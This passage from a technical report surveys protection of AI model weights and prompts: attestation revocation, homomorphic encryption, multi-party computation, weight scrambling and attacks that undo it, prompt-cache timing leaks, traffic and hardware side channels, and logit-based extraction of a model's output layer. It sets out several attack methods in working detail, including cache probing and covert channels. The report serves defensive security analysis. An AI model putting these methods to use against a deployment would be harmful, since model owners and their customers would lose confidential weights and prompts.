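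Revocation removes a compromised machine from the approved list. Sakurai notes that a chipmaker may take a while to revoke its own certificate, whereas an organisation can immediately withdraw one it issued itself. But somebody first has to discover that the key was stolen, and a machine whose key has leaked can still report that it is fully updated. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one, so a reset is a sensible precaution when a machine changes hands. On Milan, the seed is in the chip's fuses, so the owner has to stop accepting that processor. Revocation also cannot protect weights that a thief has already decrypted.

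The owner should therefore assume that an attestation key will eventually leak, and require more than a valid report before releasing the model's key. For the one-terabyte model, the key service could accept requests only from the processors in the rented server over a private network connection. It could allow one release for each planned restart and require two employees to approve any other request. A thief with a forged report would then also have to imitate one of those processors, reach the private network and time the request to match a planned restart. Keeping fewer copies of the encrypted weights would also help, because a thief needs the weights as well as the key.

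Each additional operator that runs the model is another place from which the weights could leak. Sending the same request to several operators can help with integrity, because one honest operator may be enough to expose a false answer. An owner that adds a second site to keep its service running should apply the same custody rules at both.

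## Protecting weights without trusting the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights inside the chip, so anyone who breaks the chip's protection or forges its attestation report may be able to steal them. Two cryptographic methods, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, can keep readable weights off the operator's machines. Both are very slow, and most published systems use them to protect the customer's prompt but leave the weights exposed. A faster compromise is to keep a small part of the model in a TEE and run the rest in scrambled form on an ordinary GPU.

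### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Suppose a customer encrypts the number 5 and sends it to a server. The server multiplies the ciphertext by a weight of 7 and returns the result, which the customer decrypts to get 35. The server cannot read the 5 or the 35, but it needs the unencrypted weight to do the multiplication.

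Most language-model systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift the packed numbers (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Cerium*). Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it through a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured how much time this takes in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. Their ciphertexts allow 13 multiplications in a row between refreshes, and one refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an H100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Their system takes 544 seconds to generate one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Roughly 395 of those seconds are spent on the 1,072 refreshes each token needs.

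A model's non-linear steps use up the budget fastest. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions, which requires exponentials and division. CKKS supports neither, so the server approximates them with polynomials, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* that larger models produce a few extreme values. The polynomial must then be accurate over a wider range, which takes more multiplications.

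Encryption also rules out shortcuts that depend on the data. When Kanpak and Unat's server chooses the next word, it has to process the whole vocabulary because the chosen word must stay hidden from it. Routing each token through only part of the model would probably save no computation either, because the choice of part would reveal something about the token.

### Why the weights usually stay readable

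Jayashankar and colleagues assume two parties, a user and a model provider that runs its own server. The server holds the weights unencrypted, and the encryption hides the user's prompt from the provider. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) also aim to keep the weights confidential, but only from the user. Neither design considers a third party, so if the model's owner rents the server, the cloud company can read every weight.

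The server could hold encrypted weights instead. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists this as one of two common arrangements, and *FAME* (2025) describes a model provider that uploads an encrypted model to a cloud company. Few systems do this for language models because of three difficulties.

The first is speed. If the prompt is encrypted as well as the weights, every multiplication by a weight involves two ciphertexts. Park and colleagues say this takes much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

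Memory is also a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, needs 112 terabytes once its weights are encoded for CKKS. They compress this more than a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in how the unencrypted weights are encoded. The same compression would not work on encrypted weights, because they look random.

The last difficulty is that the prompt, weights and answer in an ordinary CKKS system all have to use the same key. A customer who held the key could decrypt the weights, so the model's owner has to keep it and decrypt every answer. This is feasible on a rented server but defeats much of the purpose of installing a model on a customer's premises. Kanpak and Unat also mention an attack that can recover the key of a scheme like CKKS if the server sees decrypted results. A customer that runs the server and reads the answers might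 be able to attempt it.

### Splitting the weights among several machines

Secure multi-party computation divides each secret among machines that different organisations control. Suppose the owner splits a weight of 7 into 3 and 4 and gives one part, called a share, to each of two machines. The customer sends both machines the input, 5. The first computes 3 × 5 = 15 and the second 4 × 5 = 20. The customer adds the results to get 35, and neither machine has seen the original weight.

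Real systems use random shares and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does. If the limit is 100, the owner might split 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. The operator of a machine that holds only 61 learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has a second share that would produce it.

Hiding the input makes multiplication harder. Suppose the customer splits the 5 into 2 for the first machine and 3 for the second. The product is now (3 + 4) × (2 + 3), which includes 3 × 3 and 4 × 2. Each of those terms needs a share from each machine, so neither machine can calculate it alone.

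*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) solves this with three machines. For example, a weight of 7 is split into 1 + 2 + 4 and an input of 5 into 1 + 1 + 3. Each machine receives two of the three shares of each number, so at least one machine can multiply any given weight share by any given input share. The machines divide the nine products among themselves and get 4, 12 and 19, which add up to 35. They then disguise these partial results with random numbers that cancel out, and exchange them for the next step. Two-machine systems often use random numbers prepared in advance instead.

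The machines therefore have to communicate every time they multiply two secrets. Non-linear steps need even more communication because they often involve comparisons. PUMA approximates GeLU, a common non-linear function, as zero for inputs below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. The machines have to apply the right formula without learning which range the input is in.

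If the two machines in the first example collude, they can add 3 and 4 to get the weight. In PUMA, any two of the three machines together hold all the shares. Renting all the machines from one cloud company would therefore give no protection against that company. The owner might never find out about the collusion, because copying a share doesn't change the answers. PUMA also assumes that every machine follows the procedure correctly, even if its operator is curious.

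When a model is deployed on a customer's premises, the customer could run one machine and the model's owner another. The customer would then never have the complete weights, but every answer would depend on a fast connection to the owner, so this arrangement cannot work at an air-gapped site.

### Speed and data sent

Some published speeds measure how long a model takes to read a prompt, and others measure how long it takes to generate each token. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the time for a 128-token prompt, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports the time two machines take for one pass over 128 tokens.

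For comparison, an A100 GPU can read about 2 terabytes of memory per second. Llama-3-8B occupies 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so reading all the weights once takes about 8 milliseconds, a rough estimate of the time an ordinary system needs per token.

| Method and source | Model | Hardware | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference (estimate) | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 0.008 seconds per token | Prompt and answer |
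| Homomorphic: You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds to read the prompt | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Homomorphic: Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds per token | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Homomorphic: Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 seconds per token | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Homomorphic: Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 seconds per token | Encrypted prompt and result |
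| Multi-party: Ma and colleagues | GPT-Neo (about 1.3 billion parameters) | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 5.1 seconds per pass | 3.9 gigabytes per pass |

On the same A100, the encrypted version of Llama-3-8B takes about 12,000 times as long per token as the estimate for the unencrypted version. This is within the 10,000- to 100,000-fold slowdown that *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives for full language models under homomorphic encryption.

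The homomorphic encryption systems differ in how much they encrypt and how they were timed. Park and colleagues accept up to 4,096 input tokens but encrypt only the last 128, which suits a long public document followed by a private question. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of the model separately and added up the times. Kanpak and Unat's system is much slower, but it chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready. They say the earlier systems require the customer to decrypt each result, pick the token and send it back encrypted.

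Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. In September, the open-source system Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. In November, TurboFHE took 94.5 seconds, also on one H100. The customer also has to send the server special keys for computing on its ciphertexts. These keys typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes, according to Jayashankar and colleagues.

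Multi-party computation has similar hidden overhead. Each pass in Ma and colleagues' GPT-Neo test also used 66 gigabytes of single-use keys, which a trusted dealer would have to prepare and distribute. Ma and colleagues also projected that a long-distance connection would increase the running time for BERT-large, a model with about 340 million parameters, from the 3 seconds they measured between two GPUs to 23 seconds.

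Earlier two-party systems sent far more data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that Iron (2022) sent about 285 gigabytes and BOLT (2024) sent about 60. It also reports that BumbleBee (2025) takes about eight minutes per token to run the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors.

None of the encrypted results in the table include the overhead of hiding the weights from the operator. The four homomorphic systems keep the weights readable on the server, and Ma and colleagues treat them as public by default, although their method can also work with secret weights. PUMA does split the weights, and it needed about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B in 2023.

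*EncFormer* (2026) describes hybrids that use homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications and multi-party computation for the non-linear steps. These hybrids avoid the worst overhead of each method, but converting data between the two adds further overhead.

### Scrambling the weights for an ordinary GPU

Most phones and laptops have no GPU with a confidential mode, and their main processor's TEE is too slow to run a whole language model. Developers have therefore tried dividing the model between the TEE and the ordinary GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) sorts earlier designs into five groups. Four keep some of the weights in the TEE: the first layers, the last layers, randomly chosen middle layers, or the weights with the largest values. The fifth keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE and scrambles the weights of the other layers before giving them to the GPU. The study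 found these designs less secure than their developers had believed.

Later work has concentrated on scrambling the weights. For example, a layer might have two columns of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 1). The TEE multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU sees (15, 5) and (2, 4). For the input (4, 1), the GPU returns 65 and 12. The TEE divides these by 5 and 2 and swaps them back to get the correct answers, 6 and 13. Unscrambling the results takes the TEE much less computation than multiplying the matrices would.

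The weakness is that (15, 5) still points in the same direction as (3, 1). Many companies start from a public model and adjust it with private data, which changes the direction of most columns only slightly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ArrowMatch attack from *Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this. ArrowMatch compares the scrambled columns with those of the public model to undo the reordering, then uses the victim model's answers to work out the scaling. Five widely used schemes had this weakness.

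Wang and colleagues proposed a fix called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. This changes the columns' directions, but the TEE can still correct the GPU's results with little computation. They argued that undoing ArrowCloak would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Because every column contains some of the same secret vector, a standard statistical technique can find that vector's direction and remove it. Their attack needed only the public model and the scrambled weights, with no queries to the victim. It correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns, and the reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. They also showed that the hardness argument was flawed, because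 Wang and colleagues had rewritten their problem to resemble Learning with Errors without showing that solving it would solve Learning with Errors.

Using more secret vectors helps only partly. With 512 of them, the stolen model gave the same answer as the original on 48% of inputs, about as often as guessing would on that two-way task. But the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, and the TEE had to do more work.

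*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why scrambling methods that need little computation keep failing. Adding an independent random number to every weight would be secure, but the TEE would then have to do a multiplication as large as the one it gave to the GPU. Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure, and attackers look for that structure. The paper's attack works on three 2025 schemes (ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO).

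They also propose a repair that mixes both the rows and columns of each matrix. In their tests, models stolen despite the repair were on average no better than ones copied without access to the weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the repair, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed for, so an owner should wait for independent attempts to break the new scheme before relying on it.

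These attacks depend on a public model related to the stolen one. A model that its owner trained from scratch and never published would be harder to unscramble this way, but that is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker might find a related model or a method that doesn't need one.

Some split designs protect prompts and answers instead of weights. Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), hides them from a cloud company by running some steps in a confidential virtual machine. The weights stay on the cloud company's own GPUs, so Talaria doesn't protect them from that company.

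### Which models and budgets each method suits

| Method | Who can read the weights | Who can read the prompts | Practical use at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | Model owner and platform operator | Customer | Classification with small language models; slow answers from models of up to about eight billion parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption of weights | Model owner | Customer; also the model owner if it handles the prompts | Simple scoring models |
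| Multi-party computation on split weights and prompts | Model owner, or enough colluding machines | Customer, or enough colluding machines | Models of up to about a billion parameters, with independent operators and a fast network |
| Scrambled weights | Model owner, and anyone who can undo the scrambling | Customer, on its own device | Models on phones and laptops whose theft the owner could afford |

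Encrypting prompts is practical when the model gives its whole answer in one pass. The TurboFHE system runs BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters that can classify text, in 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. Generating text takes much longer. At Yu and colleagues' speed, a 100-token answer from Llama-3-8B takes about 2.7 hours. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that short paragraph costs more than $5. An ordinary system could produce it in about a second.

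With multi-party computation, 100 passes through GPT-Neo would take about eight and a half minutes, transfer 390 gigabytes and use up 6.6 terabytes of keys. A bank might accept that much time and data for a few valuable decisions a day, but it would be too much for a chatbot.

The one-terabyte model has 125 times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. If the time per token grew in proportion to the number of parameters, homomorphic encryption would need more than three hours per token on one A100, even with the weights readable. Scrambling would save the owner little because its rented server already has GPUs with a confidential mode, and TEEs caused a slowdown of less than 7% in earlier benchmarks. The owner should therefore keep the whole model inside TEEs. If a customer might attach a memory probe, the owner could instead offer that customer access over the network or a less valuable model.

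## Leaks through timing, caches and leftover memory

Someone who cannot read a model's memory can still get information from its response times, the size of its encrypted messages or the power its chips use. Security engineers call these unintended sources side channels. A customer with an ordinary account can time answers, an eavesdropper on the network can measure messages, and a tenant on the same machine can detect when shared hardware is busy. Most of these leaks reveal customers' text or the kind of model that is running, and very few reveal the model's weights.

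### How a shared cache gives away prompts

When a prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the serving software can reuse that part of the KV cache, and the first token arrives sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested this on an A100 GPU with a seven-billion-parameter model and prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

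If all customers share one cache, an attacker can test a guess about what someone else has sent. The attacker sends the guessed text, and a fast first token suggests that the guess was right.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. The attacker sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared 250 of the attacker's response times with 250 for new prompts. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests. The victim and attacker were first the same account, then two accounts in one organisation, then two unrelated accounts.

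Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this to the providers, at least five made changes.

The audit also revealed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, has a decoder-only architecture, which OpenAI had not published. The model answered faster when a prompt began like an earlier one, even though the two ended differently. This is possible only if each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, as in a decoder-only model. In the main alternative, every token's results depend on the whole text, so a new ending would make the stored results useless. An attacker can run this test with a single account, so giving each customer a separate cache does not prevent it.

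Recovering an unknown prompt word by word is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried and failed, partly because every guess enters the cache, so a later fast reply may only reflect the attacker's own earlier guess. An attacker on vLLM also has to guess a whole 16-token cache block correctly to see any effect. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks.

Prompts that follow a standard form are far more exposed. Addagada gives the example of a banking application that always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by a number and a month. The attacker knows everything except the number, and an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values. Checking whether a particular customer's number is in the cache takes a single request, though the result may be unclear because network delays blur the timing.

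### What providers have changed

OpenAI now states that organisations do not share caches. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's models may still have thousands of users inside one organisation, so OpenAI recommends assigning each user a separate cache key to guard against what it calls "cache-hit probing". OpenAI's service also reports how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker who can see that number does not need to measure response times.

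According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, on its own service and on Microsoft's. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, it separates them only by organisation. A customer that relies on workspaces to keep two departments' caches apart would lose that separation by moving to Bedrock.

In April 2025, a vLLM contributor with the username dr75 (2025) proposed an optional cache salt, an extra value that the software mixes into the label of the first cache block. Each label depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts cannot share any blocks. GitHub's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (2025) rates the leak as low severity and lists version 0.9.0 as the fix. After updating, the operator still has to give each customer a salt to prevent the leak.

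Companies that forward requests to AI providers can undo the providers' separation between customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts' caches separate when customers contacted them directly. But all three showed some cache sharing between customers when the same requests went through OpenRouter, which by default uses its own account with each provider. At Groq, all the test requests from a second customer hit the first customer's cache, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

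*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in five open-source programs for passing on requests. The researchers also tested 28 of the models on OpenRouter and found sharing between accounts on 12, which carried about a third of the token volume they considered. On one live route, they recovered eight consecutive pieces of a test prompt they had planted, so step-by-step recovery is possible under favourable conditions. The company in the middle cannot always fix this by opening more accounts, because providers may limit them. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a company with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share a workspace.

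An owner that offers its model through such companies should therefore test the whole route, using two accounts and a long random prompt.

### The price of separate caches

Separate caches cost time because customers can no longer reuse each other's results. If a cached prompt takes 0.1 seconds, an uncached one takes 1.0 and a fraction h of prompts hit the cache, then:

mean wait = 0.1h + 1.0(1 − h)

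At a hit rate of 60%, the mean wait is 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 seconds. If separation lowers the hit rate to 40%, the mean wait rises 39%, to 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 seconds. Yan and Zhang (2026) measured a similar effect in *Mirage*, where separation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as the load grew.

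The more customers' prompts have in common, the more the hit rate falls. Gu and colleagues expected separation to have little effect, since different people rarely send the same long text. That is true of ordinary conversation, but coding assistants and other agents put the same long instructions before every request. All 17 such sets of public instructions that Sun and colleagues examined were longer than 1,024 tokens. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* says that salts work "without compromising performance", which is reasonable only for customers whose prompts have little in common.

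Separate caches also take up memory. In the running example, each 16-token block takes about 4.2 megabytes, so 2,000 tokens of system instructions need 125 blocks, or about 524 megabytes. Separate copies for 100 customers would take up 52 gigabytes, about 12% of the space left for the cache.

A service could avoid most of this by sharing the public instructions and separating only what follows. Addagada estimates that with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the first token would take about 41 milliseconds, which would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing. Sun and colleagues calculated that a similar split would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Neither figure was measured on a working service. vLLM's salt cannot yet start partway through a prompt. The method suits only instructions that the owner does not mind revealing, because an attacker could still test guesses about the shared part.

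Yan and Zhang propose sharing the whole cache between users but delaying replies to suspicious requests so that they look uncached. Their system, Mirage, detects when someone tries many different continuations of the same opening, then holds back the whole reply while the GPU carries on with other work. In their tests, three known attacks did little better than guessing, and the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. But Mirage doesn't delay the first few guesses. An attacker who wants to check a single account number might need only those few, so separate caches are safer for prompts with a standard form.

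### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained a program to recognise the topic of a conversation from these patterns. An eavesdropper has to see the user's traffic, as an internet provider can, but needs no access to the user's device or the server.

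The program identified the topic almost perfectly for many of the 28 language models tested. For many models, it found 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering without raising a false alarm, even when unrelated conversations outnumbered relevant ones by 10,000 to one. An eavesdropper could use those matches to choose people to investigate, even while missing most of the conversations.

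McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. A service could hide much more by padding the complete answer to a standard size before sending any of it, but the user would then have to wait for the whole answer.

### Contention on shared hardware

Two tenants on the same machine may have separate memory but still compete for the same connections, counters and controllers. When one tenant is busy, the other's work slows slightly, and a program can measure the delay.

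*NVBleed* (2025) describes this effect on the NVLink connections between GPUs. By measuring traffic on the link, a program on one GPU could identify which of 18 applications was running on another. The attack also worked between virtual machines connected by an NVLink that was otherwise idle.

Hardware partitions don't always prevent such leaks. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it uses each page of the CPU's memory and moves busy pages into its own memory. Tenants in separate hardware (MIG) partitions still share the counters and the driver that moves the pages. An ordinary tenant could time how long its own pages took to move and use this to identify the language model in another partition with about 90% accuracy. It could also estimate how many tokens the model had processed.

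NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It said the leak was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since it reveals neither weights nor text. But a company cannot rely on MIG on a GH200 to hide which model it uses or how long its customers' prompts are.

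Tenants who each have a whole GPU may still share the server's ordinary memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program on one GPU repeatedly timed its own reads from that memory. The reads slowed down while a language model on another GPU was writing there, and the length of the slowdown showed how long the model's answer was. If a model's refusals were shorter than its normal answers, the attacker could also tell when it had refused a request.

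This attack works only on models that keep sending data to ordinary memory, usually because they don't fit in GPU memory. A standard vLLM setup that moved its cache in short bursts did not leak measurably. The full attack also failed on about a third of new victim processes. The one-terabyte model fits in GPU memory, so this attacker would have little to measure. Operators can also assign tenants to separate memory controllers, a defense that almost eliminated the signal when tested.

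Contention is more dangerous if the attacker already has a program inside the victim's machine. That program can send out ones and zeros by creating busy and idle periods. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second this way, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500. At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 13 seconds and two kilobytes of pseudocode take about 13 minutes. The one-terabyte model would take about 30 years even at the faster rate, so malicious code could leak a key or a valuable technique this way, but not the weights.

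### Leftover GPU memory

Timing gives an attacker only hints about the data, but uncleared memory can contain the data itself. Each computing unit on a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. On many GPUs, local memory kept its contents when one program finished and another started.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrated the problem with two small programs. The "writer" filled local memory with known values. The "listener" allocated local memory and copied what was already there without writing to it first. An attacker could use the listener to capture a language model's responses, and needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the same GPU. Researchers had already found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, some of them between virtual machines, so *LeftoverLocals* showed that chipmakers had not dealt with a known type of flaw.

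The remedy is to clear the memory before another program can use it, which adds a little time to each switch. An auditor can repeat the test by running the writer as one tenant and the listener as another. The auditor should also check what data remains in memory when the operator reassigns a whole GPU to a new customer.

### Power and electromagnetic emissions

A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, as do its electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who knows a model's inputs can measure this variation to test guesses about its weights. Suppose the chip multiplies an input of 5 by an unknown weight. A weight of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary, while a weight of 4 gives 20, or 10100. If the chip uses more power to handle more ones, it should draw more power when the weight is 3. Over many inputs, predictions based on the correct weight should match the measurements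 best.

A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a programmable Xilinx chip in which different types of layer left recognisable shapes in the power readings. The attacker could count the layers in simple models by counting the repetitions. The attack is harder on chips that do many operations at once, such as GPUs.

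In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores, which do most of the computation in large models. They targeted a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, using a probe held just above its exposed chip. In work they describe as exploratory, they also detected emissions from an RTX 4090 running a language model 100 centimetres away, behind glass.

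Three of the same researchers then helped study how far such attacks could go. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with perfect measurements. Fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover an AES key. Making a working copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With a realistic amount of noise, even the first layer took more than ten million.

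The attack is difficult partly because different weights can produce the same rounded result, and partly because the data varies less in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker fewer differences to compare. An approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than an exact one, but the number still grows exponentially with depth, so stealing a trillion-parameter model this way is not a realistic threat at present. A company that has adjusted only a small part of a public model is at greater risk, because the attacker needs only the weights that changed.

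| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Result | Recovers weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NVBleed* | NVIDIA GPUs joined by NVLink | A program on a linked GPU | Distinguished 18 applications | No |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | One GH200 divided with MIG | An ordinary tenant | Identified language models with about 90% accuracy; token count off by 4.6 on average | No |
| Song and colleagues | Workstation and servers with several RTX GPUs | An ordinary tenant on another GPU | 0.99 correlation with answer length; up to 95.5% balanced accuracy on refusals | No |
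| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | A probe just above the chip; known inputs | Extracted weights from a two-layer network | Yes, from a very small model |
| Horvath and colleagues, at 100 cm | RTX 4090 | A receiver nearby; known inputs | Detected emissions from a language model | Proof of concept only |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulation | Perfect measurements; known inputs | Copied an 11-layer network but not a 21-layer one | Approximately |

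### Defences and confidential computing

Confidential computing hides the contents of memory, but most of these leaks come from timing, size or power use. Song and colleagues' attack works without the performance counters that NVIDIA disables in confidential mode. Encrypting NVLink hides the data but not how busy the link is. Memory encryption also creates a leak of its own, through the patterns in encrypted memory that made TEE.fail possible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically studied how language models' memory use might leak from a trusted execution environment. The lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

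The owner of the one-terabyte model rents the whole server, which already avoids contention with other tenants and most of the risk from leftover memory. The owner still has to separate its customers' caches and disguise its network traffic. Power and electromagnetic measurements are mainly a concern on a customer's premises, where the customer can leave a probe in place for months.

| Leak | Main defence | Price | Does confidential computing help? |
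|---|---|---|---|
| Cache timing | A separate cache for each customer | Longer waits and more cache memory | No; the serving software still answers cached prompts faster |
| Packet sizes and timing | Padding, grouped tokens, extra packets | More traffic and less smooth answers, for partial protection | No; the eavesdropper watches traffic outside the machine |
| Contention | A whole server, or separate memory controllers for each tenant | Idle capacity, or less freedom in placing tenants | Very little; shared parts still slow down |
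| Leftover GPU memory | Clearing memory between programs and tenants | A short delay at each switch | Yes; the GPU blocks outside access and wipes its memory at shutdown |
| Power and emissions | Guards, shielding and a ban on other devices nearby | Building and staff costs | No; the chip still calculates with unencrypted numbers |

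## What outputs and outgoing traffic give away

Even a perfectly isolated model has to send outputs to customers. Someone who collects enough of these outputs may be able to work out part of the model's structure or train a rival model on them. An attacker who takes over the serving software can also send out the weights over the same connection that delivers the outputs.

### Recovering a layer from the scores

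Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by its last matrix of weights, the output layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider can use these scores to find how many numbers the hidden vector contains and recover most of the information in the output layer.

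Suppose the hidden vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the model scores three tokens as a, b and a + b. One prompt might give the scores (2, 3, 5) and another (4, 1, 5). An outsider who sees only the scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. The scores contain just two independent numbers, so the hidden vector must have two.

The same reasoning works at full size. If W is the output layer and g is the hidden vector for one prompt, the scores are z = Wg. An attacker who collects the scores for n prompts can put them side by side in a matrix:

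Q = WH

Here H contains the n hidden vectors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, W is 100,000 × 4,096 and H is 4,096 × n. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of the matrices multiplied, so the rank of Q is at most 4,096. It reaches 4,096 once the attacker has tried enough different prompts, then stops rising.

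Rounding errors blur this slightly, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction. The variation falls sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, Carlini and colleagues found the drop after 2,047 directions.

The decomposition also gives the attacker WG, the output layer multiplied by an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix G. The attacker cannot determine G from the scores, because (WG)(G⁻¹g) equals Wg for any invertible G, and so cannot recover the layer's original weights. In a trillion-parameter model with these dimensions, the output layer has about 410 million weights, or 0.04% of the total.

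Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (normalised scores) for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token for comparison. An attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, so finding a vector size of 4,096 takes roughly 4,100 × 4,100 ÷ 4, or 4.2 million, queries.

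| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests, confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and, for less than $1,000, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096.

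Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen output layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it, because non-linear steps lie in between. A rival can use the attack to learn how wide the model is, but still cannot run the model.

### What restricted interfaces still reveal

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, which the 2024 attacks depended on.

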